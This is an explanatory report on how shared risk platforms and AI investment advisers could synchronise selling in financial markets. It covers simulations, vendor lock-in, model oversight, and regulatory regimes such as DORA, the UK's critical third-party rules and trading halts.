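Kohli measures the danger with a kind of VaR for AI selling, which is the five-day market fall caused by the advisers' own trading that is exceeded only 1 per cent of the time. It was 0.6 per cent when AI advisers managed 1 per cent of the market, 1.4 per cent when they managed 5 per cent and 2.2 per cent when they managed 15 per cent. Older automated advisers that held the same opinions but reviewed each client about once a month, on different days, caused much less selling. The AI advisers' figure was 1.5 to 1.9 times as high, though the estimates are rough.

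Kohli also replayed past crises with AI advisers managing a tenth of the market. In 2020, when the shares in the sample fell by 39.7 per cent, the advisers would have deepened the fall by 8.6 percentage points. In the 2008 crisis they would have raised the market's lowest point slightly, because they sold early and began buying back before the market reached it. The advisers made fast crashes worse because their volatility estimates all jumped within days.

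### A measure of fragility and seven remedies

A supervisor can't see inside every adviser, so Kohli proposes an index that needs only market-wide totals:

fragility = Y × σ × √q ÷ (1 − κ)

- q is the typical size of the AI advisers' combined daily buying or selling, as a share of market volume.
- σ is the market's daily volatility.
- Y measures how strongly orders move prices.
- κ measures feedback, the extent to which a price fall caused by the advisers leads them to sell more.

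If the combined orders become four times as large, the index doubles. Raising κ from 0 to 0.2 increases it by a quarter.

To test the index, Kohli generated 240 artificial markets with different settings, calculated the index from the first half of each market's history and used it to forecast the worst selling in the second half. In markets held back for the test, the index explained 56 per cent of the variation, the AI advisers' share of the market explained 23 per cent, and the concentration of AI providers explained none. These results are limited evidence for the index because it rests on the same assumptions about how orders move prices as the artificial markets do. Real markets may break those assumptions, and nobody yet collects the totals needed to check.

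The simulation also tested remedies one at a time:

| Change | Effect on the worst market-wide selling |
|---|---|
| Ten equal AI providers | no change |
| Much more personalised advice | +6% |
| Large random variations in advisers' views | +12% |
| Spreading each trade over five days | −24% |
| A cap on AI trading on days of heavy orders | −35% |
| Different settings for each adviser's risk rules | −52% |
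| The last three together | −63% |

More varied opinions even made matters slightly worse. When advisers agree, some shares already have many buyers and others many sellers. In this model, a further sale then moves the price less than it would in a balanced market. That effect depends on how the model assumes orders affect prices, so it is a weak argument against variety. Random variations also made the advisers trade far more and cost their clients up to 2.3 per cent a year.

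The best remedy depended on the risk rule. When all the advisers reacted to volatility, varying their settings cut the worst selling by 65 per cent, and slower trading cut it by 19 per cent. When they all reacted to losses, slower trading cut it by 34 per cent, while varying their settings made no clear difference. A volatility estimate jumps for every adviser at once, however fast they trade, so it helps if some respond later than others. A rule based on losses produces sudden large sales, and slower trading spreads these out, which gives buyers time to arrive.

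Kohli's simulated advisers follow fixed equations and are not AI models. An AI model that could read the news during a panic might predict that everyone else was about to sell, and behave quite differently. The simulation also leaves out bonds, which make up most of the positions on Aladdin and are often harder to sell than the shares of large companies.

### Would more AI providers help?

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity, reach a gloomier conclusion in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. Lee is the same researcher who found that AI agents herd less than people. Nagaraj and Lee argue mathematically that when many AI agents depend on one foundation model, adding more agents does not reduce the danger of a fault in that model. If a fault can do irreversible harm, they write, monitoring won't remove the risk, so the remedy is to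 limit dependence on any single model beforehand. Their numbers are only illustrations, and their conclusion about monitoring assumes that a reviewer can't stop the harmful action in time. That may be true of an order that an agent executes in a second, but not of a loan that a committee approves next week.

Kohli's simulation appears to contradict them, since spreading clients over ten providers did nothing to reduce the worst selling. But that selling came from the risk rules. In a separate test, Kohli made AI models misread the news for five days, and there the number of providers mattered a great deal:

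| Who misreads the news | Share of clients affected | Fall in the market |
|---|---|---|
| The largest chatbot provider | 80% | 1.05% |
| The largest provider to businesses | 40% | 0.67% |
| One of ten equal providers | 10% | 0.19% |
| Every provider | 100% | 1.2 to 1.3% |

Having several providers protects the market when one of them makes a mistake. It doesn't help when they all take in the same false story, as in the experiment with false commentary, or when risk rules force everyone to sell.

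In all these market experiments, the AI trades without human approval. Most asset managers have not given AI that authority, and a person who must approve an order may notice that a story is false or wait for a second source. The results are therefore better evidence of how markets could behave if firms handed trading decisions to AI than of how they behave in 2026. The results would apply sooner if the people approving orders relied on summaries from the same models.

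Official bodies also worry that firms could lose access to the models altogether. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* for November 2026 lists "heavy reliance on a small cluster of third-party providers" among the factors that make failures more damaging. *Good AI, bad for banks?* (Kerbl, 2025) compares the assessments of five institutions, including the International Monetary Fund and the Bank of England. The four risks they mentioned most were dependence on a few suppliers, herding, cyber attacks and opaque models.

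After a US export-control directive covered two advanced AI models in June 2026, their provider suspended access, abruptly cutting off users in Europe. As Lagarde recounted in her speech, access to one model returned within weeks, while the other remained available only to organisations vetted by the US administration. A European bank can prepare for a technical fault at one American provider by signing a contract with another, but that contract would be no use if the next directive covered both.

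## What a firm can see, overrule and replace

A second supplier is useful only if a firm's staff can tell when the first supplier's figures are wrong and can move the work in time. The best evidence on whether they can comes from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which visited ten asset managers to see how they chose and oversaw their risk models and other portfolio software. The firms varied in size and investments. Some bought nearly everything from one supplier, others combined tools from several, and the rest built their own.

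For the FCA's *Asset management portfolio tools* (2020), officials met senior executives from the investment business and from the teams that check it, but did not test whether the software or the back-up plans worked. They named no firms or suppliers and mostly wrote "many", "several" or "some" instead of giving numbers. Since August 2025 the FCA has labelled the review historical. Elizabeth Budd, a lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *FCA finds gaps in funds' portfolio management processes*, called it "limited in scope and depth" but urged firms to consider it carefully. The review is good evidence that certain weaknesses existed, but only weak evidence of how common they are now.

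### Understanding a model someone else built

Many of the firms found it hard to oversee their models, partly because they could not recruit and keep enough technical experts. Several mainly checked that staff had followed procedures and looked closely at only a sample of models. The FCA thought the sample was too small at some firms. A procedural check can confirm that someone approved a model, but it is unlikely to find a fault like AXA Rosenberg's missing conversion.

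Buying everything from one supplier made oversight easier in some ways. Staff retyped fewer figures, and everyone worked from the same data, which firms called a "single source of truth". But a firm with two systems is alerted to a possible error when their figures differ. If one system supplies every figure, an error can go unnoticed because the figures match everywhere from the trading desk to the risk committee.

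Updates are a particular weak point because suppliers send them often, sometimes urgently, and the updated software has often behaved in ways users did not expect. Some firms relied heavily on the supplier's tests without clearly understanding what those tests left out. For example, a supplier might test an update on ordinary bonds, while one client mostly owns bonds with unusual repayment terms. More careful firms kept new code separate until they trusted it. Some firms that were changing systems ran the old and new tools side by side, which was hard work but showed them the new software's faults.

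Many suppliers run user groups, where clients can learn about planned changes and press for different ones. Some firms stayed away because they thought they already had enough influence, though the FCA could not always tell why they thought so. Firms that built their own tools, however, said that even fairly large clients struggle to influence a supplier. In the Consumer Bankers Association's *Joint Trade TPRM Roundtable* (2026), trade groups for American banks have since asked regulators to recognise the "reality of bargaining power dynamics" between banks and suppliers. These groups have an interest in lighter supervision, but their complaint fits what the asset managers said.

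AI seems to have widened the gap between using a model and overseeing it. Aldridge and Krawciw found that only 24 of 75 large American money managers that disclosed using AI also reported a formal policy for governing it, though some of the others may have a policy they did not mention in their filings. Aldridge and Krawciw also polled finance professionals on LinkedIn, and 88 per cent said their firm had no working system for governing AI agents. Respondents chose whether to answer, so the figure may be far from typical.

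### The right to overrule

The FCA found that firms had not always defined or written down when a portfolio manager could change or overrule a model's output. Many said they had picked a particular risk model partly because they believed it was expected by investment consultants, who advise pension funds on which managers to hire. The FCA concluded that some firms were using tools they were not fully committed to, and that nobody could be sure how much weight their managers gave the results.

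A manager who uses a model only to satisfy consultants may ignore it, in which case the shared model has less influence than its customer list suggests. Clients may then wrongly believe that the model controls their risk. A manager who distrusts the model may also still follow it when the decision matters, if the firm has no clear rule for overruling it.

People also tend to accept automated advice with too little checking, which psychologists call automation bias. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students do a simulated flying task that included watching gauges. Some had a computer that warned them of problems and was right most of the time. When the computer missed a problem, these students caught it only about six times in ten, while students without the computer caught almost all of the same problems. Students with the computer also often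 followed its wrong advice, even though reliable gauges contradicted it. In a follow-up experiment, *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), the same researchers found that people made fewer of these mistakes when they had to answer for their performance.

The students were not professionals and had little at stake, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a trading desk. *The Incentive Effect of Scores* (Paravisini and Schoar, 2013) reports a more encouraging result from a randomised trial that gave credit scores to committees deciding on small-business loans at a Colombian bank. Committee members worked harder and reached more decisions, even when they only expected to see the score later. Expecting a score apparently made them use their own information better. A firm could copy this by asking managers to write down their own estimate of a portfolio's risk before they see the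 platform's.

Overruling a model more often does not always improve decisions. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied American judges who are given an algorithm's recommendation when deciding whether to release people before trial. They found that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and that most of these decisions were no better than chance. The other 10 per cent did better. The right to overrule a model is therefore most valuable when the people who hold it have relevant information the model does not use.

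### Why a good override usually looks like a mistake

Suppose a platform produces 1,000 risk figures and 20 are seriously wrong. A skilled manager suspects 80 per cent of the wrong figures but also 10 per cent of the right ones. That makes 16 justified suspicions and 98 false alarms, so only 14 per cent of the manager's suspicions are justified.

Overruling the model may still be worthwhile. Suppose trusting a wrong figure costs $10 million and overruling a right one costs $1 million. Each suspicion the manager ignores then costs $1.40 million on average, while each one the manager acts on costs $0.86 million. But a boss who counts mistakes will see that six out of seven overrides were wrong. Because managers also fear being wrong alone, most will leave the figure as it is.

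A second model helps a great deal if its errors are independent. Suppose its results also conflict with 80 per cent of the wrong figures and 10 per cent of the right ones. Of the figures the manager objects to, about 13 wrong ones and 10 right ones will then conflict with the second model too, so a manager who acts only on those objections will be right 57 per cent of the time. A second model fitted to the same price history would help much less.

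Managers also have a reason to accept the model's figures because they usually have to explain a departure, but often sign nothing when they comply. Firms have good reasons for this rule, since German banks that were free to set their own estimates tended to understate risks. But when a manager wrongly accepts a figure, there is often no record of the decision. BlackRock calls the waivers for its cash funds infrequent, which could mean that the limits are sensible or that managers avoid asking. A firm could find out which by reviewing a random sample of the figures its managers accepted as well as the ones they challenged.

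### Why leaving takes years

Lock-in is the cost and delay that keep a firm with a supplier it might otherwise leave. Some of the firms told the FCA they saw choosing a single integrated package as almost irreversible.

The firm first has to move its holdings, past trades and prices into the new system, which may store them differently. If the old system includes a bond's unpaid interest in its price and the new one records it separately, a careless transfer will misstate the value of every bond. Firms said that problems with data quality and format often made their projects late and over budget.

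The firm must also rebuild its compliance checks. If it has 500 clients whose mandates contain 40 rules each, someone has to enter and test 20,000 rules. A mistake in any of them could block a legitimate order or let through a forbidden one.

According to Henderson and Walker, Aladdin's users have to reshape how they operate to fit the system. One client that spent three years moving onto it compared the process to "changing a tyre while speeding round a racetrack". A firm that leaves has to undo those changes while still trading. Before it switches, it also has to test the new system with every kind of asset it owns and with realistic numbers of orders, which firms found difficult.

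Contracts make it harder to time a change of supplier. The firms' contracts often had break clauses of two to five years, but firms were very reluctant to use them. If a firm can leave at the end of 2030 and the move takes three years, it has to choose a new supplier by the end of 2027 and pay for both systems during part of the changeover. If it first becomes unhappy in 2029, it will probably have to extend the old contract.

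Even a cheaper rival may not be worth the cost of switching. Suppose a firm pays $10 million a year and a rival offers equally good software for $8 million. Running both systems for two years costs an extra $16 million, and moving data and retraining staff costs another $9 million. The firm then saves $2 million a year, so it needs 12.5 years to recover the $25 million. If it looks only ten years ahead, the current supplier can charge up to $2.5 million a year more than the rival without losing the customer. For the same reason, a supplier can keep a client that thinks the supplier's risk model is slightly worse than a competitor's.

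Several firms told the FCA that long relationships with suppliers were due more to the difficulty of switching than to satisfaction. Pricing can also discourage clients from leaving. Henderson and Walker reported that BlackRock offered discounts to institutions that both invested in its funds and signed up to Aladdin. Leaving the platform could therefore make the funds more expensive too.

### Refusals and exits

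Amundi's decision to take Pioneer off Aladdin shows that a large firm can leave. The circumstances were unusually favourable, because the takeover meant combining the two firms' systems anyway and Amundi had its own software to move Pioneer onto. Henderson and Walker reported in 2020 that Pioneer was the only big client to have left publicly, although some rivals offered cheaper and more flexible terms. Any later departure on that scale has attracted little publicity.

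The Los Angeles County pension fund had an easier decision because it turned down Aladdin's risk tools before it depended on them. A fund that refuses at that stage loses little more than the time it spent on the search. Once a firm has entered its 20,000 rules, its fear of "groupthink" would have to be very strong to justify giving up the tools.

Asset managers do change other suppliers. Investment Week's *Range of services and technology among top reasons asset managers switch* (2026) reports that better technology and a wider range of services were among the main reasons for switching in a survey by Carne Group, which itself supplies services to fund managers. The survey concerns outside services in general, so it does not show that firms can easily replace the platform that holds their positions.

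### When the software stops or makes a mistake

The ten firms had generally thought too little about how they would cope with outages of different lengths. They often assumed that interruptions would be few and short, and some seemed to believe that certain suppliers were "too big to fail". The FCA saw little evidence for this confidence. The comparison with banks is also misleading, because a government can rescue a bank by giving it money but cannot restart a platform that way after a cyber attack has corrupted its data.

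Suppose a platform stops at nine in the morning. The traders can probably manage for a day by telephone, using last night's list of holdings and keeping a record by hand. By the third day the list may contain mistakes and leave out new deposits, and nobody can say with confidence whether an order would breach a mandate. Some of the firms would have reached this point sooner, because they backed up their data too rarely or stored copies that did not match. The executives said a back-up that would let them work normally through a long outage was prohibitively expensive. A daily copy of all holdings, stored outside the platform, would cost far less and at least let a firm see what it owned and estimate its VaR with a simple formula.

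If a supplier's mistake causes losses, the firm may have to compensate its clients. Suppliers' contracts typically limited their liability, especially for indirect losses such as missed profits, and firms weren't always sure when they could recover losses from the supplier. Suppose a faulty update costs a manager's clients $50 million and the contract caps the supplier's liability at one year's fee of $10 million. The manager could owe the other $40 million, even though its staff had no access to the code. Courts may also not accept the software as an excuse. Aldridge and Krawciw cite a tribunal that held Air Canada responsible for what its chatbot had told a customer.

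This division of liability gives the user a strong reason to check the model and the supplier a weaker one. That would work well if the user could inspect the model's internal workings.

### What regulators ask of banks

Bank regulators have written the most detailed advice on checking models. In *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, told banks to validate bought models as well as their own and to review each model at least once a year. The guidance is built around "effective challenge", meaning criticism by informed, objective people who can get a model changed. Such people need competence, a reason to speak up and enough influence for others to act. The AXA Rosenberg employee who found the error had the competence and a reason to speak up, but not enough influence.

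On 17 April 2026 the two regulators and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced this guidance. They also withdrew the OCC examiners' handbook on models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the idea of effective challenge but lets banks decide how often to check each model. The new guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion of assets. The regulators will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it, but they can still act if poor management of models makes a bank unsafe or leads it to break the law.

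The new text allows for the possibility that suppliers may keep their code, data and methods secret. A bank should still learn how a bought model works, compare the model's forecasts with what happens and record the reasons for any changes the bank makes. IBM's comparison describes this part as shorter than the 2011 version, under which banks were also expected to plan for the end of a supplier relationship.

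The 2026 guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because the regulators consider them too new and fast-changing. In November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a separate framework for them, in which it calls AI "super intelligence", following an executive order. The OCC suggests that controls could become stricter as potential harm grows, however simple the technology. A basic agent that can make payments may need closer human oversight than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. The framework does not create expectations for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). But examiners in routine examinations ask, among other things, how a bank manages AI suppliers and whether it has a "kill switch", according to *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026).

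Britain's rules on overrides are more demanding. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, expects a bank to have written policies on when staff may adjust or override a model, and to make a senior executive responsible for model risk. Under the PRA's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), in force since May 2024, a bank must also satisfy itself that a supplier's model has passed checks as strict as the bank's own, and should then test the model against the bank's own results.

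Most known users of risk platforms fall outside this guidance. The American guidance is for banks, and the PRA applies its principles only to banks and similar firms that use their own models to calculate capital, not to insurers. Asset managers and pension funds follow other rules, such as the FCA's requirement that a firm be able to keep working through an unforeseen interruption.

### Why every firm can pass the same test

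Even a bank that follows the guidance perfectly will not learn how many others use its model. Suppose 40 banks buy the same VaR model, which is supposed to be wrong on 1 per cent of trading days but is wrong on 2 per cent. International rules have long treated up to four such days in a 250-day trading year as acceptable. Each bank should expect five such days, but has a 44 per cent chance of seeing four or fewer and passing the test.

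If the banks' portfolios were unrelated, they would together record about 200 bad days instead of the expected 100, and anyone who added up the results would spot the fault. But if the banks own much the same assets, their bad days will coincide. Forty tests then provide little more evidence than one, and the chance that every bank passes is still about 44 per cent.

US and UK regulators ask banks to consider models together as well as one by one. The Federal Reserve mentions common assumptions and data that could make several models fail at once, and the PRA wants each firm to list all its models and how they depend on one another. Both are concerned with the models inside one firm, so a bank with ten models from the same supplier should notice the problem. If 40 banks each have one model from that supplier, no bank can tell from its own list that the others use the same supplier.

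Validation can even make models more alike. One recommended check compares a model's results with those of alternatives. If most of the alternatives come from the same few suppliers, an unusual model will look wrong even when it is right. Traders found something similar when a monthly service compared their CDO valuations with the market average.

The dates of the bad days would be more revealing than how many there were, but each bank knows only its own dates. If all 40 banks had their bad days on the same four dates, they probably owned similar assets, used the same model, or both.

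## What supervisors can see and stop

A supervisor that oversees all 40 banks can check whether their large losses fall on the same days. Berkowitz and O'Brien (2002) did something similar in *How Accurate Are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?*, using records that six large American banks had given their regulators. Losses exceeding VaR were rare but clustered, notably between August and October 1998, when Long-Term Capital Management was failing.

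Doing this for the users of a risk platform would be much harder. Supervisors license and inspect firms one at a time. Asset managers, insurers and pension funds usually have different supervisors, often in different countries, and few of these firms send anyone a daily record of VaR and losses. The platform's supplier may have no supervisor at all. BlackRock needs a regulator's permission to manage funds, but not to sell risk software, so for most of Aladdin's history no authority was responsible for overseeing it.

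### How asset managers escaped designation

After the 2008 crisis, the US Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council to bring large financial companies other than banks under closer supervision. The council is a committee of regulators led by the Treasury secretary. It can place such a company under Federal Reserve supervision if the company's distress or activities could threaten the country's financial stability. In 2013 and 2014 it designated the insurers AIG, Prudential and MetLife and the lender GE Capital for this supervision.

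Asset managers looked likely to follow. In *Asset Management and Financial Stability* (2013), the Treasury's Office of Financial Research warned the council that fund managers might crowd into the same investments and that their customers might all withdraw money at once. The industry replied that the assets a manager invests belong to its clients. A bank may fail if its loans lose a tenth of their value, but if a fund's shares fall that much, its investors bear the loss and the manager earns lower fees. In July 2014 the council told its staff to study the industry's products and activities instead of individual firms. A year later the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators from the largest economies, shelved its own plan to single out individual asset managers worldwide.

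The industry's argument was sound, but it was about whether a manager could go bankrupt. A company with plenty of money can still send a wrong risk figure to hundreds of institutions. The council's first screening test measured a company's assets, debts, derivatives and leverage, so it would have missed a software supplier with a strong balance sheet, no matter how many firms relied on its software.

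The council came close to the subject once, in December 2014, when it asked for comments on the danger of many asset managers relying on a few outside firms for services such as pricing and portfolio risk management. No designation or rule for risk platforms followed. All four companies the council had designated lost that status by October 2018, and no asset manager has ever been designated.

### Europe names its critical suppliers

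European regulators, by contrast, can directly oversee critical third parties, which are outside suppliers that many financial firms depend on. In the European Union, this power comes from the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. Every financial firm must keep a register of its technology service contracts, and regulators use the registers to find the suppliers whose failure would do the most damage.

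The first list came out on 18 November 2025, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), and contained 19 companies. National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector* names the big cloud companies, which rent out computing power, and Bloomberg and London Stock Exchange Group among those listed. Bloomberg sells portfolio risk analysis, so the list included one supplier of risk models. It did not include BlackRock, MSCI, SimCorp or any company that mainly develops AI models.

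Britain moved more slowly but went further. Its regime began with a 2021 warning from the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee about reliance on a few suppliers (HM Treasury, 2024). Parliament created the powers in 2023, and the rules took effect on 1 January 2025. They covered no suppliers until July 2026, when the Treasury, which decides whom to designate, named the first four: Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle.

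The Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg and three other companies to its list of critical third parties on 17 November 2026 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). The designation covers only specific systemic services. For BlackRock, that service is almost certainly the Aladdin Enterprise platform, which the company mentioned in its response. A financial regulator now had direct powers over the supplier of the best-known risk platform because other firms depend on it, thirteen years after The Economist's article about BlackRock's models.

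### What the powers cover

The British regulators can demand information, test a supplier's resilience, and make and enforce rules for it, according to HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. Suppliers must manage risks to their critical services and keep regulators and customers informed during major incidents. Under DORA, a European authority can inspect a supplier and recommend changes, which the supplier may reject if it explains why. A supplier that refuses to hand over information or admit inspectors faces a penalty of up to 1 per cent of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day it refuses, for up to six months.

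As a last resort, national authorities in the EU can order financial firms to suspend their use of a supplier, and British regulators can bar a supplier from serving the firms they regulate. If a platform takes years to leave, either step would cause much of the disruption the law is supposed to prevent. BlackRock therefore has little reason to fear a sudden ban, and the regulators' influence depends mostly on information, publicity and persuasion.

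These powers address technology failures caused by outside suppliers, which made up a third of the failures in DORA's first annual report, according to *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026). But a shared model can also do harm while it is working properly. *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (FCA, 2026) states that oversight covers only the resilience of a supplier's services to financial firms.

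A two-day Aladdin outage would clearly be the regulators' business. A faulty update that corrupted the prices of a million bonds probably would be too, because the rules protect the integrity of data as well as access to it. But suppose BlackRock shortens the price history in its model, the risk figures for bank bonds rise by a fifth, and 200 clients sell in the same week. Every calculation is correct and the service never stops. The regulators could ask BlackRock about the change, but nothing in a regime built around resilience clearly entitles them to object to it. They would have to look to the clients, each of which has followed its own limits.

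Designation could make clients less careful if they took it as an endorsement of the supplier. The FCA says that designation is not the same as authorisation, and that firms remain responsible for checking their suppliers and planning for failures. *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (Financial News, 2026) reports that, during the consultation on the British rules, financial firms asked for more accountability and information from suppliers, while the suppliers wanted to keep their costs down.

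Jurisdiction is another limit. Some companies on the EU list are European subsidiaries of American groups, and regulators' control over the cloud providers could still be limited, according to Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*. Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (2026) reports that British and European authorities agreed in January 2026 to coordinate their oversight. The agreement should spare them from asking the same supplier for the same documents twice, but it does not give them power over an American parent company.

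### AI developers are next

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee called for major AI and cloud providers to be designated as critical third parties by the end of the year (Morrison Foerster, *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*, 2026). The cloud companies are now on the list, but none of the nine British designations went to a company whose main business is AI models.

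The EU may be the first to supervise AI developers directly. At a meeting in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials indicated that specialist AI developers were likely to come under DORA, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026).

Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are already designated under DORA, provide part of the AI supply by selling access to foundation models through their clouds. A regulator can ask these companies how they would keep a model available, but their answers would not show whether ten banks' trading assistants would all misread the same central bank statement. Bringing the model's developer under DORA would not settle that question either.

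### What the United States dropped

The Bank Service Company Act of 1962 lets American bank regulators examine some of the companies that work for banks. It does not cover a platform's work for asset managers or pension funds, which makes up much of Aladdin's business.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) tried to fill part of this gap. In October 2022 it proposed that investment advisers check outside suppliers of important functions before hiring them, monitor them afterwards and name them in a regular filing. The proposal covered portfolio management, investment models and trading software. Anyone could have used those filings to count how many advisers depended on a given supplier. Hester Peirce, a commissioner who voted against the proposal, argued that advisers' duty to their clients already required them to supervise the work they outsource. That is a fair point about each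 adviser, but the duty would not produce a list of which advisers use which suppliers.

A second proposal, made by the SEC in July 2023, covered predictive analytics, a term broad enough to include most AI that guides investors. The SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, had warned about shared AI models in a 2020 paper with Bailey, but the proposed rule dealt with conflicts of interest. It would have required a firm to eliminate or neutralise the effect of any software that put the firm's interests ahead of its customers'. A model that led every adviser in the country to sell the same bonds would have complied as long as it did not put the advisers' interests first.

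The SEC withdrew both proposals on 12 June 2025, along with twelve others. That left American asset managers with their general duty to clients and the requirement to have written compliance policies. Bank regulators revised their model-risk guidance in April 2026, but it does not require anyone to count how many banks share a model.

### What regulators know about shared models

DORA's registers are the best record so far of which financial firms depend on which technology suppliers. A firm must record which function each supplier supports, how hard the supplier would be to replace and whether the firm has a plan for leaving. For important functions, it must also list subcontractors down the supply chain. In the earlier example of an insurer and a pension fund that bought news summaries from different companies, a regulator could in principle discover that both companies used the same foundation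 model. But the registers omit the details that matter for herding: which version of a risk model a firm uses, how close the firm is to its limits and when its managers overruled the model.

Since 2018 European trading firms have had to report which algorithm made an investment decision, but each firm assigns its own codes. If two firms buy the same algorithm and call it A17 and ZX4, the regulator sees two algorithms. When the SEC designed its confidential form for private funds in 2011, it asked large hedge funds what method they used to calculate value at risk and how much historical data they put into it, but not who had supplied the model.

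Bank supervisors can compare models more directly by giving every bank the same imaginary portfolio. In an exercise the Basel Committee published in January 2013, the capital that banks' models required for one such portfolio ranged from about €13 million to €34 million. Using the same portfolio is close to an ideal test for a model monoculture, because differences in the results cannot come from differences in holdings. The committee, however, treated much of the variation as a fault to correct, because it feared that some banks were choosing models that understated their risks. European regulators now run similar comparisons every year and question banks whose results are unusual.

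Supervisors have good reason to question banks whose risk estimates are too low, given how German banks understated their risks. But a bank that wants to avoid these questions will move its estimates towards the average, and nobody in this process is responsible for keeping the models different enough. Supervisors could also use the same results to track whether all the banks' estimates are converging.

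Supervisors learn about firms' use of AI mainly from surveys. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that the Bank of England and the FCA found outside suppliers' AI in 53 per cent of the systems that matter most to British financial firms. In their 2024 survey, the three most-used model suppliers accounted for 44 per cent of the suppliers that firms named. Supervisors can use such a survey to detect concentration, but not to tell whether two firms that use the same model end up making the same trade.

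The FSB reported in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) that most authorities were at an early stage of monitoring AI adoption. They lacked agreed definitions, so their figures were hard to compare across countries, and they struggled to judge how critical an outside AI service was to the firms using it.

The Bank of England has also asked firms what they would do in an imaginary market shock. In an exercise completed in 2024, about 50 banks, insurers, funds and other firms reported their planned trades, learned something of how others had responded, and then answered again. Some funds were counting on loans that the banks did not intend to make. Inspecting any single firm would not have revealed this, because each plan looked sensible alone. The method also captures the effects of shared models without anyone having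 to identify those models. However, people may behave differently in a real panic, and the exercise takes many months, so it cannot warn anyone about a sale already under way.

### Stopping the market

Once selling has started, the oldest remedy is to close the market for a while. The Brady task force recommended coordinated trading halts after the crash of 1987, and American exchanges introduced them the following year. Under the current rules, a 7 per cent fall in the S&P 500 stops share trading across the country for 15 minutes. A 13 per cent fall stops it again, and a 20 per cent fall ends trading for the day. The first two halts apply only until 3.25 p.m.

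The exchanges used these halts four times in March 2020:

| Day | Halt began (New York time) | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9.34 a.m. | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9.35 a.m. | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9.30 a.m. | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12.56 p.m. | −5.2% |

On three of the four days the market closed below the level that had triggered the halt, though it never fell by the 13 per cent that would have triggered a second one. The table can't show what would have happened without the halts.

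A halt may also encourage the selling it is meant to interrupt, because investors who expect one have a reason to sell before it starts. Economists call this the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model to show how a halt can make prices more volatile as they approach the threshold, which makes the halt more likely.

China's experience looks like an extreme case of the magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell before a halt. In January 2016 China introduced a 15-minute halt after a 5 per cent fall and closure for the day after 7 per cent. On 7 January shares reached the first threshold within a quarter of an hour of opening. When trading resumed, they took only about two minutes to reach the second. Regulators abandoned the system that night, after four trading days. The two thresholds were so close together that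 anyone who still wanted to sell after the first halt had to hurry. An American working group of exchanges and trading firms examined March 2020 and found no significant magnet effect. Its members had an interest in defending the system, but the wider gap between the American thresholds makes the finding plausible.

Short pauses seem to work best when the trading itself is causing the trouble. On 6 May 2010 a fund's automated program sold $4.1 billion of S&P 500 futures when investors were already nervous, and prices collapsed within minutes. The futures exchange's system then paused trading for five seconds, which was long enough for buyers to return, and prices began to recover. The pause would have done little for investors facing a margin call, because they need money more than extra time.

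In the earlier example of ten funds with the same VaR limit, a trading halt after the first fall would leave every fund over its limit. Unless their risk committees granted waivers during the halt, the funds would sell as soon as the market reopened, though more buyers might be waiting by then. A halt also doesn't reverse trades already made.

Trading halts can also separate markets that depend on each other. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges halted trading in individual shares and exchange-traded funds (funds whose shares trade like a company's) 1,278 times. Dealers normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its holdings by trading one against the other. When trading in some of the holdings stopped, dealers could not tell what the fund was worth, and several funds fell much further than the shares they owned.

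Most of the positions on Aladdin are bonds, which trade mainly through dealers and electronic networks, so there is no single exchange to close. Adrian (2026), of the International Monetary Fund, warned that circuit breakers and kill switches may be less effective in private or fragmented markets than in the markets where they have helped before.

### Buying what everyone is selling

A central bank can act as a buyer with unlimited cash and no risk limit, while a trading halt only allows time for buyers to appear. When investors were selling US government bonds in March 2020, the Federal Reserve bought more than $1 trillion of them in about five weeks. Vissing-Jorgensen (2021), in *The Treasury Market in Spring 2020 and the Response of the Federal Reserve*, found that the purchases lowered bond yields more than the announcements did.

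Company bond prices recovered mostly because the Federal Reserve promised to support the market. It made that promise on 23 March, through programmes that could eventually have reached $750 billion. Prices recovered strongly well before its first purchase on 12 May, and it bought only about $14 billion of company bonds and funds that held them in total.

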